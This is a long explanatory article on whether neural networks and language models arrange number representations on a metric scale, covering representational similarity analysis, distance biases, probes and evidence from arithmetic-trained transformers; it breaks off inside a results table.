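# Do neural networks place numbers on a metric scale?

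## What it would mean for a network to have a number line

Neural networks represent every input, whether a sentence, an image or a sum, as vectors, which are long lists of numerical values that the network transforms step by step into an output. Two vectors of the same length have a distance between them, as two points on a map do. Numbers also have distances between them. For example, 52 is 1 away from 53 and 38 away from 90. Loosely speaking, a network has a number line if the distances between its vectors for numbers follow the distances between the numbers themselves.

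Suppose a network computes 17+35 and then 91−39. Both equal 52, and the network may form intermediate vectors that depend on that result. If the network has a number line, these vectors should lie closer to the ones for 53 than to the ones for 90. Nothing in the network's design guarantees this. Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* that the characters themselves don't indicate that 2 is larger than 1. The network has to learn any order among them from training.

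### Numerals, tokens and hidden states

A numeral is a written form of a number. "52" and "fifty-two" are different numerals with the same value, and the expression 17+35 also has that value, although it doesn't contain the numeral 52. A language model, which is a network that predicts how a text continues, receives text as tokens, the units that a program called a tokenizer cuts it into. Tokenizers cut numerals differently. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used 26 numerals between 1 and 1,000 and found that Llama-3, a model from Meta, has a single token for 25 of them. Mistral, a model of similar size, splits all 26 into a leading space and separate digits. It therefore receives 52 as a 5 followed by a 2, and if it computes the value at all, it has to do so from the separate digits.

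The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token, and it is the same wherever the token occurs. Older models had embeddings only for a fixed list of words. *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018) explains that numerals missing from the list shared one symbol for "unknown", so the distance between any two of these rare numbers was zero.

The network passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position by adding information from other positions in the text. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B, the version Cacioli studied, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries. A ten-token sentence yields 330 vectors, including the embeddings.

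The phrase "the vector for 52" doesn't specify which sentence, position and layer the vector comes from. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums and sequences. The same number had different vectors in different tasks, often in quite separate regions of the space, but the arrangement of the nine numbers relative to each other stayed much the same. Researchers who want one vector per value usually average that value's vectors over many sentences or sums, and call the average its centroid.

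### Four claims of increasing strength

The claim that a network has a number line can mean at least four things, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

1. Order: some direction runs through the space of vectors along which the values come in sequence.
2. Nearness: the whole vectors, and not just their positions along one direction, move apart as the values do. Going up from 52, or going down from it, each further value lies further away.
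3. Spacing: the distance between two vectors follows a fixed function of the two values, such as their difference or the difference of their logarithms.
4. Use: the network computes with these distances, so that changing them changes its answers in a predictable way.

The nearness claim compares only values on the same side of a number, because whether a higher or a lower neighbour is closer can depend on the scale's spacing. For example, 4 is closer to 2 than to 7 on a linear scale, but closer to 7 on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equally far apart.

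A network can represent numbers in the right order without placing close numbers near each other. If each number had two coordinates, its value and then 0 if it is even or 20 if it is odd, the first coordinate would order the numbers perfectly, but 52 would be just over 20 units from 53 and only 8 units from 60. Real models do represent parity as well as size. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model from Alibaba with extra training on mathematical text, Hu and colleagues found that the direction separating odd from even numbers is almost at a right angle (88.8 degrees) to the direction of magnitude. Whether close numbers stay near each other depends on how much of the variation between vectors comes from such other properties, and they can account for a lot of it. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) examined the numbers 1 to 100 in the language models inside several image-and-text systems. In three models of the Qwen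 family, the numbers were nearly in sequence, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, yet the main axis of variation accounted for only 27 to 35 per cent of the variation between vectors.

Order is also easy to find by accident. When Cacioli fitted a direction to 26 values in vectors of 4,096 entries, the fit was perfect at every layer. With so many more entries than values, the fit would normally be perfect even if the values were shuffled among the vectors, so a direction counts as evidence only if it also correctly places values that weren't used to find it.

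A network could place the numbers on a straight line one unit apart but leave a gap of five units between 9 and 10, where the numeral gains a digit. Nearness would hold, because further values would still lie further away. Spacing would fail, because the step from 9 to 10 should be as long as the step from 8 to 9 on an evenly spaced scale, and slightly shorter on a logarithmic one. Even without such jumps, good order does not determine the spacing. In the better-ordered group of models in *NumerosityVLM*, the average rank correlation was 0.92, but an evenly spaced scale explained 73 per cent of the variation in position and a logarithmic one explained 95 per cent.

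A network could have an evenly spaced scale without using it. For example, its vectors might lie at exactly even intervals while it answers "which is larger?" from a stored table of all pairs. Stretching or erasing the scale would then leave its answers unchanged. Cacioli found something close to this in Llama-3. At layer 23, where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest, pushing the hidden states along the direction of magnitude shifted the model's comparisons only about 1.2 times as much as pushing them in a random direction. At layer 5, where the arrangement was weaker, the ratio was about 4. The test covers a single straight direction, so layer 23 might still contribute through a more complicated readout. But the result does mean that the clarity of a scale is a poor guide to whether the model relies on it.

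### What training must not supply

Finding a number line in a network is a discovery only if nobody built it in. Training adjusts a network to lower a penalty called the loss. Language models ordinarily minimise cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regress, Don’t Guess* that cross-entropy therefore treats numbers as unordered labels and penalises a wrong answer equally however far off it is.

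Suppose the right token is 52 and two models both give it a probability of 0.6. One model puts the remaining 0.4 on 51, and the other puts it on 90. The cross-entropy is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, for both. Zausinger and colleagues propose an additional penalty that multiplies the probability of each candidate by its numerical distance from the truth. That penalty is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the first model and 0.4 × 38 = 15.2 for the second. Training with this penalty in effect rewards a network for preferring 51 to 90, so it would not be surprising if the network's vectors preserved numerical distances.

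Other designs supply the distances by giving part of the credit for the correct answer to nearby numbers, or by starting from embeddings that already place close numbers close together. All of these fall outside the question. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026), which proposes a more recent distance-aware loss, starts from the same diagnosis of ordinary training.

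In mathematics tests by Zausinger and colleagues, the extra penalty raised the accuracy of T5, a Google language model, from 64 to 75 per cent on the kinds of questions seen in training. Information about distance evidently adds something that ordinary training misses, but accuracy alone does not show how the vectors were arranged with or without the penalty.

If a model writes 52 as two tokens, one for each digit, cross-entropy scores each digit separately. A model that leans towards 51 gets credit for the 5, while a model that leans towards 90 gets none. This credit depends on matching digits rather than on being close, so 59 gets the same first-digit credit as 51, and 49 gets none even though it is only three away from 52. Ordinary training can therefore favour some near misses over some far ones without measuring numerical distance.

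### The human number line and its three effects

The idea of a mental number line is much older than language models. In 1880 Francis Galton published drawings in which his correspondents showed how they pictured numbers. The experimental work that studies of networks draw on began with *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality* (Moyer and Landauer, 1967), which examined how an educated adult tells which of two digits is larger. People might compare digits as they compare physical quantities, recall a stored inequality for each pair, or count the steps from one digit to the other.

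Moyer and Landauer asked participants to choose the larger of two digits between 1 and 9. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes the participants as female students at Stanford. They took longer, and made slightly more errors, when the digits were close together. If people counted from one digit to the other, they would be faster on close pairs, and if they recalled answers from a memorized table, there would be no reason for closeness to matter. Moyer and Landauer concluded that people convert numerals into something like physical magnitudes and then compare those, much as they would compare the lengths of two lines.

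Psychologists distinguish three effects on how quickly people compare two numbers. In the distance effect, people compare numbers faster the further apart they are, so 1 and 9 take less time than 1 and 2. (Hu and colleagues mistakenly write that the time increases with distance, though their example is correct.) In the size effect, people compare small numbers faster than large ones at equal distance, so 1 and 2 take less time than 8 and 9. The ratio effect combines the two: comparison slows as the ratio of the smaller number to the larger approaches 1, so 8 and 9, with a ratio of 0.889, are harder to compare than 2 and 3, with a ratio of 0.667.

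A formula that the psychologist A. T. Welford proposed for physical magnitudes in 1960 ties the effects together. In the notation of *Further insights into the operation of the Chinese number system*, the reaction time is

RT = a + k · log[L / (L − S)],

where L is the larger number, S the smaller, and a and k are constants. Dividing above and below by L turns the bracket into 1/(1 − S/L), so the predicted time depends on nothing but the ratio. The bracket equals 1.125 for 1 and 9, 2 for 1 and 2, and 9 for 8 and 9, which reproduces both the distance effect and the size effect. According to Zorzi and Butterworth (1999), in *A Computational Model of Number Comparison*, the formula accounts for about half of the variance in human comparison times.

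Networks do not take longer over a hard pair of numbers, as people do, so researchers need a substitute for reaction time. Hu and colleagues use cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, and treat higher similarity as equivalent to a slower response. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) used the confidence of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, but GPT-3 was too confident when comparing two numbers directly for any effect to appear. The choice of substitute affects what a result means. A distance effect in cosine similarity is evidence that the network represents nearby numbers with similar vectors, but not that it uses this similarity to compare them, because researchers can compute cosine similarity without the network ever comparing two numbers.

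The effects also don't establish a particular spacing. Zorzi and Butterworth built a small network in which each number switches on as many units as its value, like the column of a thermometer. The steps are all equal, yet Welford's formula accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in the network's response times, because the decision process introduced the compression. In the same code, the straight-line distance between 1 and 2 is the same as between 8 and 9, but the cosine similarity is the square root of S/L (the smaller number divided by the larger), which is 0.71 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second. Cosine similarity therefore shows a perfect ratio effect even though the code is not compressed.

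Psychologists disagree about the human evidence too. The Psychonomic Society's *More than a line* describes experiments by Attila Krajcsi in which people with a strong distance effect also had a strong size effect when they compared patterns of dots, but not when they compared digits. Krajcsi suggests that the distance effect for digits comes from a web of associations, like that between "cat" and "dog", and that the size effect comes from small digits being more frequent. *Arabic digits and spoken number words* reports that when people judged whether two digits were the same, the digits' visual similarity predicted response times better than their numerical distance did. Visual similarity and numerical distance are highly correlated. Both explanations, association and visual similarity, have close counterparts in the debate about networks.

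### Four accounts of what networks have

Cacioli calls the findings so far contradictory, though perhaps only because different methods bring out different sides of one representation. They fall into four accounts:

- Networks learn numerical distance from the tasks they solve, since sums and counts are easier to get right if neighbouring values have neighbouring vectors.
- Networks take the order of numbers over from language, because people use 52 and 53 in much the same sentences.
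- The vectors record digits and spelling, so that 52 lies near 53 because both begin with a 5.
- Numbers lie on circles, on which 2, 12 and 52 may coincide, or on helices, which stretch such circles out along a line.

All four would place 52 closer to 53 than to 90, so a positive answer to the opening question does not distinguish them. A better test is whether 52 lies closer to 49 or to 62. The number 49 is closer in value, while 62 is closer in spelling. On a circle that repeats every ten steps, 62 falls on the same point as 52.

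## How the distance between two numbers inside a network is measured

To find out whether a network places 52 closer to 49 or to 62, researchers need one vector for each value and a rule for comparing two vectors. They usually work in five steps. First, they choose the values, the prompts and the place in the network to read from. Second, they average the hidden states for each value into a centroid. Third, they compute the distance between every pair of centroids. Fourth, they correlate these distances with the distances between the numbers themselves. Fifth, they check whether shuffled number labels give an equally strong correlation. Neuroscientists developed most of this procedure to compare patterns of brain activity, and they call it representational similarity analysis (RSA). Cacioli applied all five steps to language models.

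### Choosing the values, the prompts and the place to read

The choice of values determines which theories the measurement can distinguish. Cacioli's 26 values are the numbers from 1 to 10, then 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Evenly spaced and logarithmic scales differ sharply over this range. The gap between 500 and 700 is 22 times as wide as the gap between 1 and 10 on an even scale, but only about a seventh as wide on a logarithmic one. Such reversals are much milder when only the numbers 1 to 9 are used.

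Every value above 15 on the list is a multiple of ten, so the list leaves out 49, 52 and 62. This makes it less suited to testing whether the vectors follow value or spelling than to testing how the scale is spaced.

Cacioli put each value into the same five carrier sentences, such as "The number [N] is a quantity", for a total of 130 prompts. In models of this type, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the five sentences can change the hidden state at the number only through the words before it.

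Cacioli read the hidden state at each number's last token. Mistral treats each digit as a separate token, so its vectors for 20 and 500 both come from the position of the final 0. Part of any closeness between the two vectors could come from that shared digit.

When a model does a sum, the result is not in the prompt, so there is no number token whose hidden state can be read. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) tests Gemma4-12B-it, a Google model that accepts text and images, on additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99. The paper uses the hidden state at the last position before the answer, at layer 43 of 48. Linear probes could already find the result at earlier positions, but replacing the hidden state changed the answer most at the last one. This is also the only position that has the same role in typed sums and pictures of sums. However, the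 model is about to output a digit there, so the hidden states for two results may be similar because the results begin with the same digit.

If researchers compute a correlation at 33 layers and report only the best one, their result will partly reflect luck. Cacioli guarded against this by registering the plan in advance. The main test covered the 16 layers in the second half of the network, and at least 9 of them had to favour the logarithmic scale. Agreement between 16 layers is still much weaker evidence than agreement between 16 independent experiments, because each layer adds something to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers share much of their content.

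### What averaging removes and what it hides

Each hidden state can be split into a part that depends on the value, a part that depends on the sentence, and a remainder specific to that combination of value and sentence. Cacioli used the same five sentences for every value, so the sentence part is the same in all 26 centroids and cancels when one centroid is subtracted from another. The remainder doesn't cancel, but averaging over more prompts makes it smaller.

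In Cacioli's data, the remainder seems to have been small. The values were arranged in much the same way in all five sentences, with intraclass correlations averaging between 0.95 and 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement). In a separate control, the distances correlated with the identity of the number token (0.93) but not with the surrounding sentence.

Averaging cannot remove anything that changes with the value. Across all the ways to write 20 as a sum of two non-negative whole numbers, the first number averages 10, and for 80 it averages 40. The centroids for 20 and 80 could therefore lie far apart because the network represents the first number, even if it has not added anything. Subtraction only partly helps to separate the two explanations. With numbers from 0 to 99, the number being subtracted falls as the result rises, averaging 39.5 when the result is 20 and 9.5 when it is 80, but the first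 number still rises with the result.

The same difficulty arises with images. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, trained networks on pictures of dots that weren't labelled with the number of dots. Pictures with more dots also tend to have a larger total perimeter and convex hull, which is the tightest outline around all the dots. After one pass through the pictures, the network's distances correlated at 0.51 with differences in number, 0.52 with differences in perimeter and 0.69 with differences in convex hull. After 200 passes, the correlations were 0.33 for number, 0.33 for perimeter and 0.30 for convex hull. If the researchers had tested only number, they would have found a clear positive correlation both times and missed that another property fitted equally well or better.

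Averaging can also hide a real scale. Suppose a network places each value n at position n during additions and at position −n during subtractions. Each task has a perfect number line, but the average over the two tasks is 0 for every value, so all the centroids coincide. A milder version is realistic, because Hu and colleagues found that the same number can occupy separate regions in different tasks. An average over such tasks falls between those regions, where the network may never place a hidden state.

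A centroid also doesn't show how widely the individual vectors are spread. The centroids of 52 and 53 may be one unit apart while the individual hidden states for 52 scatter by five units in every direction. The network processes one prompt at a time and never has access to the centroids, so it may fail to tell 52 from 53 in a given sentence even when the centroids are neatly arranged.

### From 325 distances to one correlation

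The 26 centroids form 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 pairs. For each pair, Cacioli computed the Euclidean distance, which is the length of the straight line between the two centroids, and the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Each set of distances forms a dissimilarity matrix, and only half of the matrix is needed because the distance from 5 to 9 equals the distance from 9 to 5.

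The next step is to write down what the matrix would look like if a given theory were true. Cacioli compared three possibilities for the distance between the numbers n₁ and n₂:

- Even spacing: |n₁ − n₂|
- Logarithmic spacing: |log n₁ − log n₂|
- A power law: |n₁^β − n₂^β|, with the exponent β estimated from the data

The power law gives even spacing when β is 1 and approaches logarithmic spacing as β approaches 0, with intermediate spacing for values in between. Cacioli fitted each formula to the measured distances, allowing for a constant and a scaling factor, then compared the formulas by the share of variation each explained and by their AIC, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters such as β.

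RSA itself correlates the two matrices without fitting a curve. Cacioli used Spearman's correlation, which replaces the 325 measured distances and the 325 predicted ones with their ranks and measures how well the ranks agree. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, recommend Spearman's correlation when a theory predicts only the order of the distances, and Pearson's when it also predicts their relative sizes. If a theory predicts the same distance for several pairs, they recommend a different rank correlation, Kendall's τ_A. Such ties occur with numbers, since 1 and 2 differ by as much as 8 and 9. Testolin and colleagues used τ_A for their dot pictures.

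### Testing the correlation by shuffling the labels

Each of the 26 values appears in 25 of the 325 pairs, so a small error in the centroid for 50 affects all 25 of its distances. The 325 distances therefore provide much less evidence than 325 independent measurements would, and an ordinary significance test, which assumes independence, would give a p-value that is far too small.

The Mantel test solves this by shuffling the numbers instead of the distances. The 26 centroids stay where they are, but a computer hands out the labels 1 to 1,000 among them at random and calculates the correlation again. Distances that share a centroid still share it after the shuffle, so only the connection between value and position is lost. Cacioli repeated this 10,000 times. If k of N shuffles produce a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

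p = (k + 1) / (N + 1).

The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. Juan and colleagues ran 1,000 shuffles and obtained the lowest possible value, p = 1/1001, which means that no shuffle did as well as the true labels. The actual probability of such a result may not be exactly one in a thousand.

The Mantel test checks whether the arrangement of the centroids is related to numerical value, but it doesn't show which scale fits best. An even scale and a logarithmic one can both pass easily on the same data, so Cacioli compared their correlations and AIC scores directly to choose between them. The AIC in its usual form treats the 325 distances as if they were independent, so it can show which formula fits better but exaggerates how certain the preference is.

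### Why a high correlation does not mean even spacing

Suppose a network places the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a straight line. Every doubling takes one step, so the scale is perfectly logarithmic. The six pairs look like this:

| Pair | Numerical difference | Distance between centroids |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 1 |
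| 2 and 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 and 8 | 7 | 3 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.77, because the two scales put the pairs in nearly the same order. The only reversal is that 4 and 8 differ by more than 1 and 4 do but lie closer together. A researcher who tested only the plain numerical difference would get a strong positive result and might report an evenly spaced number line, even though the step from 4 to 8 is the same length as the step from 1 to 2.

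Testing the logarithmic difference as well reveals the mistake, because its Spearman correlation with the centroid distances is exactly 1. Kendall's τ_A is 0.60 for the plain difference and 0.73 for the logarithmic one. Tied distances add nothing to τ_A, so even the logarithmic difference, which ranks the distances perfectly, scores below 1. A τ_A score therefore means little without a rival score to compare it with.

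Four values are also too few for a Mantel test. Four labels can be assigned in only 24 ways, and reversing their order leaves every distance along the line unchanged. The true assignment and its reverse therefore always score the same, so p cannot fall below 2/24, or 0.083, even if the scale is perfect.

In trained networks, distances can also correlate with numerical difference when the scale is uneven. Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026), in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, trained a network to count up to ten objects using images from a camera on a robot arm. They averaged the network's activations for each count and measured Euclidean distances between the averages. These distances correlated with numerical difference at between 0.66 and 0.76 across training conditions, but the step from one number to the next became shorter as the numbers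 grew. A logarithmic fit explained 45 per cent of the variation in those steps and a linear one 25 per cent, so the scale was uneven but not neatly logarithmic. In Llama-3, Cacioli found correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with plain difference at layers where the logarithmic matrix fitted far better.

### How variation between prompts inflates the distances

A language model produces the same hidden state every time it processes the same prompt, so its vectors don't contain the measurement noise that a brain scan does. But the five sentences used as prompts are only a sample of those a researcher could have used, and a different five would have given a slightly different centroid. The "true" centroid is the average over all possible prompts.

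This variation makes centroids look further apart than they are. If two values have exactly the same true centroid, their sample centroids will still differ a little, and the distance between them will be greater than zero. Distances cannot be negative, so these errors never cancel out. Diedrichsen and colleagues derive the size of the effect. When the prompts for the two values are independent samples, it comes to

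expected squared distance = true squared distance + V₁/m₁ + V₂/m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of prompts, and V₁ and V₂ are the total variances, meaning the average squared distance of a single hidden state from its true centroid.

For example, suppose the total variance is 10 for every value and each value has 5 prompts. Each squared distance is then inflated by 10/5 + 10/5 = 4, so true squared distances of 1 and 4 appear as 5 and 8. The second pair is twice as far apart as the first, but its measured distance is only about 1.26 times as large. A total variance of 10 is plausible because it is the sum of the variances of all the entries. In a vector with 4,096 entries, a variance of just 0.01 in each gives a total of about 41.

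If the inflation is the same for every pair, it doesn't change the ranks of the distances, so it doesn't affect a Spearman correlation. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) states that the bias should matter only to researchers who interpret the relative sizes of distances or test whether a distance is zero. Spacing depends on relative sizes, so the bias is a greater concern for Cacioli's fitted curves and estimate of β than for the rank correlations. The five shared sentences also help, because whatever a sentence adds to every value cancels out and only the remainder contributes to V.

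Unequal inflation is a more serious problem. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) explains that it adds structure to the dissimilarity matrix that the true centroids do not have. Researchers can easily introduce it by accident when they use arithmetic prompts. If they add two whole numbers from 0 upwards, there are only 2 ways to get 1 and 3 ways to get 2, but 91 ways to get 90. If they average over every available sum and the total variance is again 10, the squared distance between 1 and 2 is inflated by 8.3, and the one between 90 and 91 by only 0.2. An evenly spaced scale would then look stretched at the small end, much like a logarithmic one. With subtractions of numbers up to 99, the bias is reversed, since there are 99 ways to get 1 and only 10 ways to get 90.

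Prompts that resemble each other can also create a false pattern. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions that did not differ, but gave neighbouring conditions slightly correlated noise, with a correlation of 0.15. They then tested which of two false theories fitted the data better. Each should have won half the time, but one won in nearly 77 per cent of the simulations because the shared noise made neighbouring conditions look closer together. A number study could have the same problem if someone wrote the prompts for 53 by adding 1 to one of the numbers in the prompts for 52.

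### Removing the inflation with independent halves

The remedy is to avoid multiplying an error by itself. The researcher divides the prompts for each value at random into two halves, A and B, and computes a centroid in each half. For the values 52 and 53, the corrected squared distance is

(A₅₂ − A₅₃) · (B₅₂ − B₅₃),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Each bracket contains the true difference plus an error. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product is positive as often as negative and averages zero. What remains, on average, is the true squared distance.

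Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that the formula is equivalent to a subtraction that is easier to picture. It takes the squared distance from 52 in one half to 53 in the other, and subtracts the average squared distance from each value in one half to the same value in the other. The distance from 52 to itself should be zero, so any distance measured between the halves is inflation. In the earlier example, with 5 prompts in each half, the average squared distance from a value to itself is 4, so the apparent distances of 5 and 8 become 1 and 4 again.

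The corrected distances vary more from one sample of prompts to the next than the uncorrected ones, because they use fewer of the available products. According to Diedrichsen and colleagues, splitting the prompts into two halves doubles the part of the variance that comes from noise alone. With five groups, each multiplied with the other four, it increases by only a quarter. Some corrected squared distances are also negative. When the true distance is zero, the estimates average zero, so some of them must fall below it.

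Splitting the data fully corrects for noise only in Euclidean distances. In a correlation distance, noise pulls every correlation towards zero instead of adding a constant, and Caplette and Lippé note that splitting the data cannot completely undo this. Cosine distance has the same weakness, because random variation increases the vector lengths that the formula divides by.

### Comparing an average with a single prompt

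Noise can also distort a comparison when one side has many prompts per value and the other has only one. Juan and colleagues faced this problem when they compared arithmetic results with numbers that the model merely copies. Their copying task had one prompt for each value, such as "Repeat this number: 43 =", while each arithmetic centroid averaged many different expressions with the same result. With a total variance of 10, averaging over 50 expressions leaves a variance of 0.2, while a single prompt leaves all 10. Arithmetic centroids would therefore have matched each other better than they matched the copied numbers, even if the underlying arrangements had been identical.

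To make the arithmetic side equally noisy, they drew one expression that the model had answered correctly for each result from 10 to 89, ran the whole comparison on these single expressions, and repeated the draw 200 times. The RSA correlation was 0.633 between different kinds of arithmetic and 0.518 between copying and arithmetic. With full centroids, the correlation between different kinds of arithmetic had been 0.765. The 0.765 and 0.633 figures cover different sets of values, so averaging may not account for the whole drop, but they suggest how much a correlation can depend on the number of prompts used to compute it.

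Matching makes the comparison fair but not accurate, because noise now lowers all the correlations. The researchers could not have used independent halves instead, because a single prompt cannot be divided. They would have needed several wordings of the copying prompt.

### What linear probes measure instead

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state, with weights chosen to bring the sum as close as possible to the number's value. A probe can fit perfectly even when the distances between vectors don't match the distances between numbers. If the centroids for 1, 2 and 10 lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, all three distances are equal, even though 1 is nearer to 2 than to 10. But a linear function on the plane has two weights and a constant, so it can take any three values at the corners. The probe therefore fits perfectly, and it would fit just as well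 if the labels were swapped.

The same arithmetic explains the perfect fits of Cacioli's probe. Cacioli had planned to use the quality of the fit to select a layer for further experiments, but all the layers tied. As a substitute check, Cacioli found the direction in which the 26 centroids vary most and required its correlation with the logarithm of the value to exceed 0.80. That direction is less likely to fit by accident, because computing it doesn't use the values.

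Distances between centroids involve no fitted weights, so they cannot overfit in this way. But directions along which the vectors vary more contribute more to the distances. If magnitude is only a small part of what the vectors contain, a probe may recover it well on values it has not seen, even though the distances barely reflect it. A successful probe therefore shows that the value can be read along the right direction, while a successful distance measurement shows that the value dominates the overall arrangement of the vectors.

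### Pictures of the vectors

Many papers show number lines as pictures, usually by using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the vectors vary most and plotting the vectors along the first two. These plots leave out any variation in the remaining directions.

Shangguan and colleagues used PCA on the part of their network that processes images. In a version that also learned to predict the robot's movements, the numbers ran in a fairly straight line from small to large. In versions that learned from images alone, they formed a U. The researchers interpreted the U as a distorted number line on which 1 and 10 may end up close together. That is possible, but a U alone doesn't establish it. In the thermometer code of Zorzi and Butterworth, each number switches on one more unit than the last, so 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The step from 1 to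 2 is at a right angle to the step from 2 to 3, so the three points form a corner when plotted. With more numbers, the plot bends into a U, but 1 and the largest number are still the furthest apart. To find out whether the ends of a U are close together in the network, researchers can check the dissimilarity matrix, which lists the distance between each pair of numbers.

Another popular method, t-SNE, is designed to keep close neighbours together but can stretch or shrink larger distances, so the gaps in its plots do not measure spacing. It can show whether groups are separate, and Testolin and colleagues used it for this. Small and large numbers of dots formed distinct clusters when size and spacing increased with number. In networks that had seen the pictures only once, these clusters disappeared when size and spacing decreased as number increased.

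### When all the vectors have something in common

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin, so it is affected by any component that all the vectors share. Hidden states from similar sentences at the same layer are likely to share a large one. Suppose the vectors for four numbers have a common component of length 10 and differ only along one direction at right angles to it, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The cosine similarity is 0.995 between the vectors at 0 and 1 and 0.958 between those at 0 and 3, so the four numbers appear almost identical even though they are evenly spaced along a line.

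In this example, cosine distance preserves the order of the Euclidean distances but not their proportions. The Euclidean distance between the extremes is three times that between neighbours, but the cosine distance is about eight and a half times as large, because for small angles it grows roughly with the square of the Euclidean distance. A scale that gives a straight line with one measure therefore gives a curve with the other. If the values differed only in how far they extend along the common component, every cosine similarity would be 1, and cosine distance could not detect the scale.

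Subtracting the average vector from every vector removes the common component but can produce a new distortion. The four positions become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on a line through the origin. The two values below the average now have a cosine similarity of 1, as do the two above it, while the middle two have a similarity of −1, although all three steps are equally long. Neither a common component nor its subtraction affects Euclidean distance, so it is useful to compute both measures, as Cacioli did. At every layer, both measures gave the same best fit among the three formulas.

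### Why RSA cannot see a rotation

Suppose a network places the results of additions along a horizontal line, with 1, 2 and 3 at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the results of subtractions along a vertical line, at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). Neighbouring values are one unit apart within each task, so the two dissimilarity matrices are identical and their correlation is 1. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) would give the same score if both tasks used the horizontal line.

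This holds for any rotation. If Q is a matrix that rotates vectors, then

‖Qx − Qy‖ = ‖Q(x − y)‖ = ‖x − y‖,

because a rotation changes the direction of a difference but not its length. Mirror images and shifts leave distances alone as well, so RSA also cannot tell a line that runs from small to large from one that runs from large to small. Juan and colleagues point out that two other common measures of similarity, centred kernel alignment and canonical correlation analysis, have the same blind spot for rotations.

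This is an advantage when comparing two separately trained networks, whose individual axes have no reason to correspond, or when comparing a network with a theory about numerical distance, which has no axes at all. A method that required matching directions could not make either comparison. But the difference between equal and rotated directions matters inside a single network. A later layer that reads magnitude from the horizontal axis would get 1, 2 and 3 from the additions above and 0 from every subtraction. Juan and colleagues had to intervene on the hidden states to find out whether their directions were equal or rotated. They found that directions learned from typed sums steered the answers to pictured sums much better after a rotation and a change of scale.

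## The case that arithmetic and counting networks learn numerical distance unprompted

A network that has to get sums right may end up with evenly spaced numbers even if its training only marks answers right or wrong. The best argument for this starts from addition itself. Suppose the network represents each number n by a vector f(n), and adds two numbers by adding their vectors, so that

f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b).

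Then f(2) is f(1) + f(1), f(3) is f(2) + f(1), and in general f(n) = n · f(1). The numbers lie on a straight line, and the distance between any two of them is their numerical difference times the length of f(1). This even spacing follows from using the same operation for every sum, so the network doesn't have to be rewarded for keeping 52 near 53.

A network that adds vectors can handle new pairs of numbers immediately, whereas one that stores every answer separately can't produce a sum it hasn't stored. In counting, if each new object adds the same vector v to the network's state, the state after n objects is the starting state plus n · v, so the counts are again evenly spaced along a line.

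Both derivations assume that the network uses vector addition. But training rewards any mechanism that produces correct answers, so experiments are needed to show whether networks develop such a scale.

### Transformers trained on written mathematics

Russin and colleagues studied two transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, trained on 112 million mathematics problems, including algebra, calculus and probability. The networks read each problem one character at a time and had to write the exact characters of the answer. Neither the characters nor this training signal contains numerical distances.

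One network was a standard transformer with about 44 million parameters. The other, the TP-Transformer, had about 49 million and an extra component meant to represent the role each symbol plays in an expression. The researchers tested both on six forms of expression:

1. (x₁ + x₂) / x₃
2. (x₁ · x₂) / (x₃ · x₄)
3. x₁ + x₂ · x₃
4. (x₁ + x₂ · x₃) / x₄
5. (x₁ + x₂) / x₃ + x₄
6. (x₁ + x₂) / x₃ + (x₄ + x₅) / x₆

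Each form had about 200 generated problems, with single-digit numbers and whole-number answers no greater than 20. None of these exact problems appeared in training, although some training problems had the same forms.

They then measured Euclidean distances between the networks' vectors for different problems. The reported results use queries, which are vectors that each layer computes to determine which other positions a symbol takes information from. Other kinds of vector gave similar results. The test has two parts. Vectors at a digit should be close when the digits are close, and vectors at an operator, such as the plus sign in (x₁ + x₂) / x₃, should be close when the results of that operation are close. The Spearman correlations were:

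| Vectors at | Compared with differences in | TP-Transformer | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a digit | that digit's value | 0.440 | 0.436 |
| a digit | another digit in the same problem | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| an operator | that operator's result | 0.310 | 0.314 |
| an operator | another operator's result | 0.122 | 0.167 |
| other symbols in a sub-expression | the sub-expression's result | 0.201 | 0.189 |

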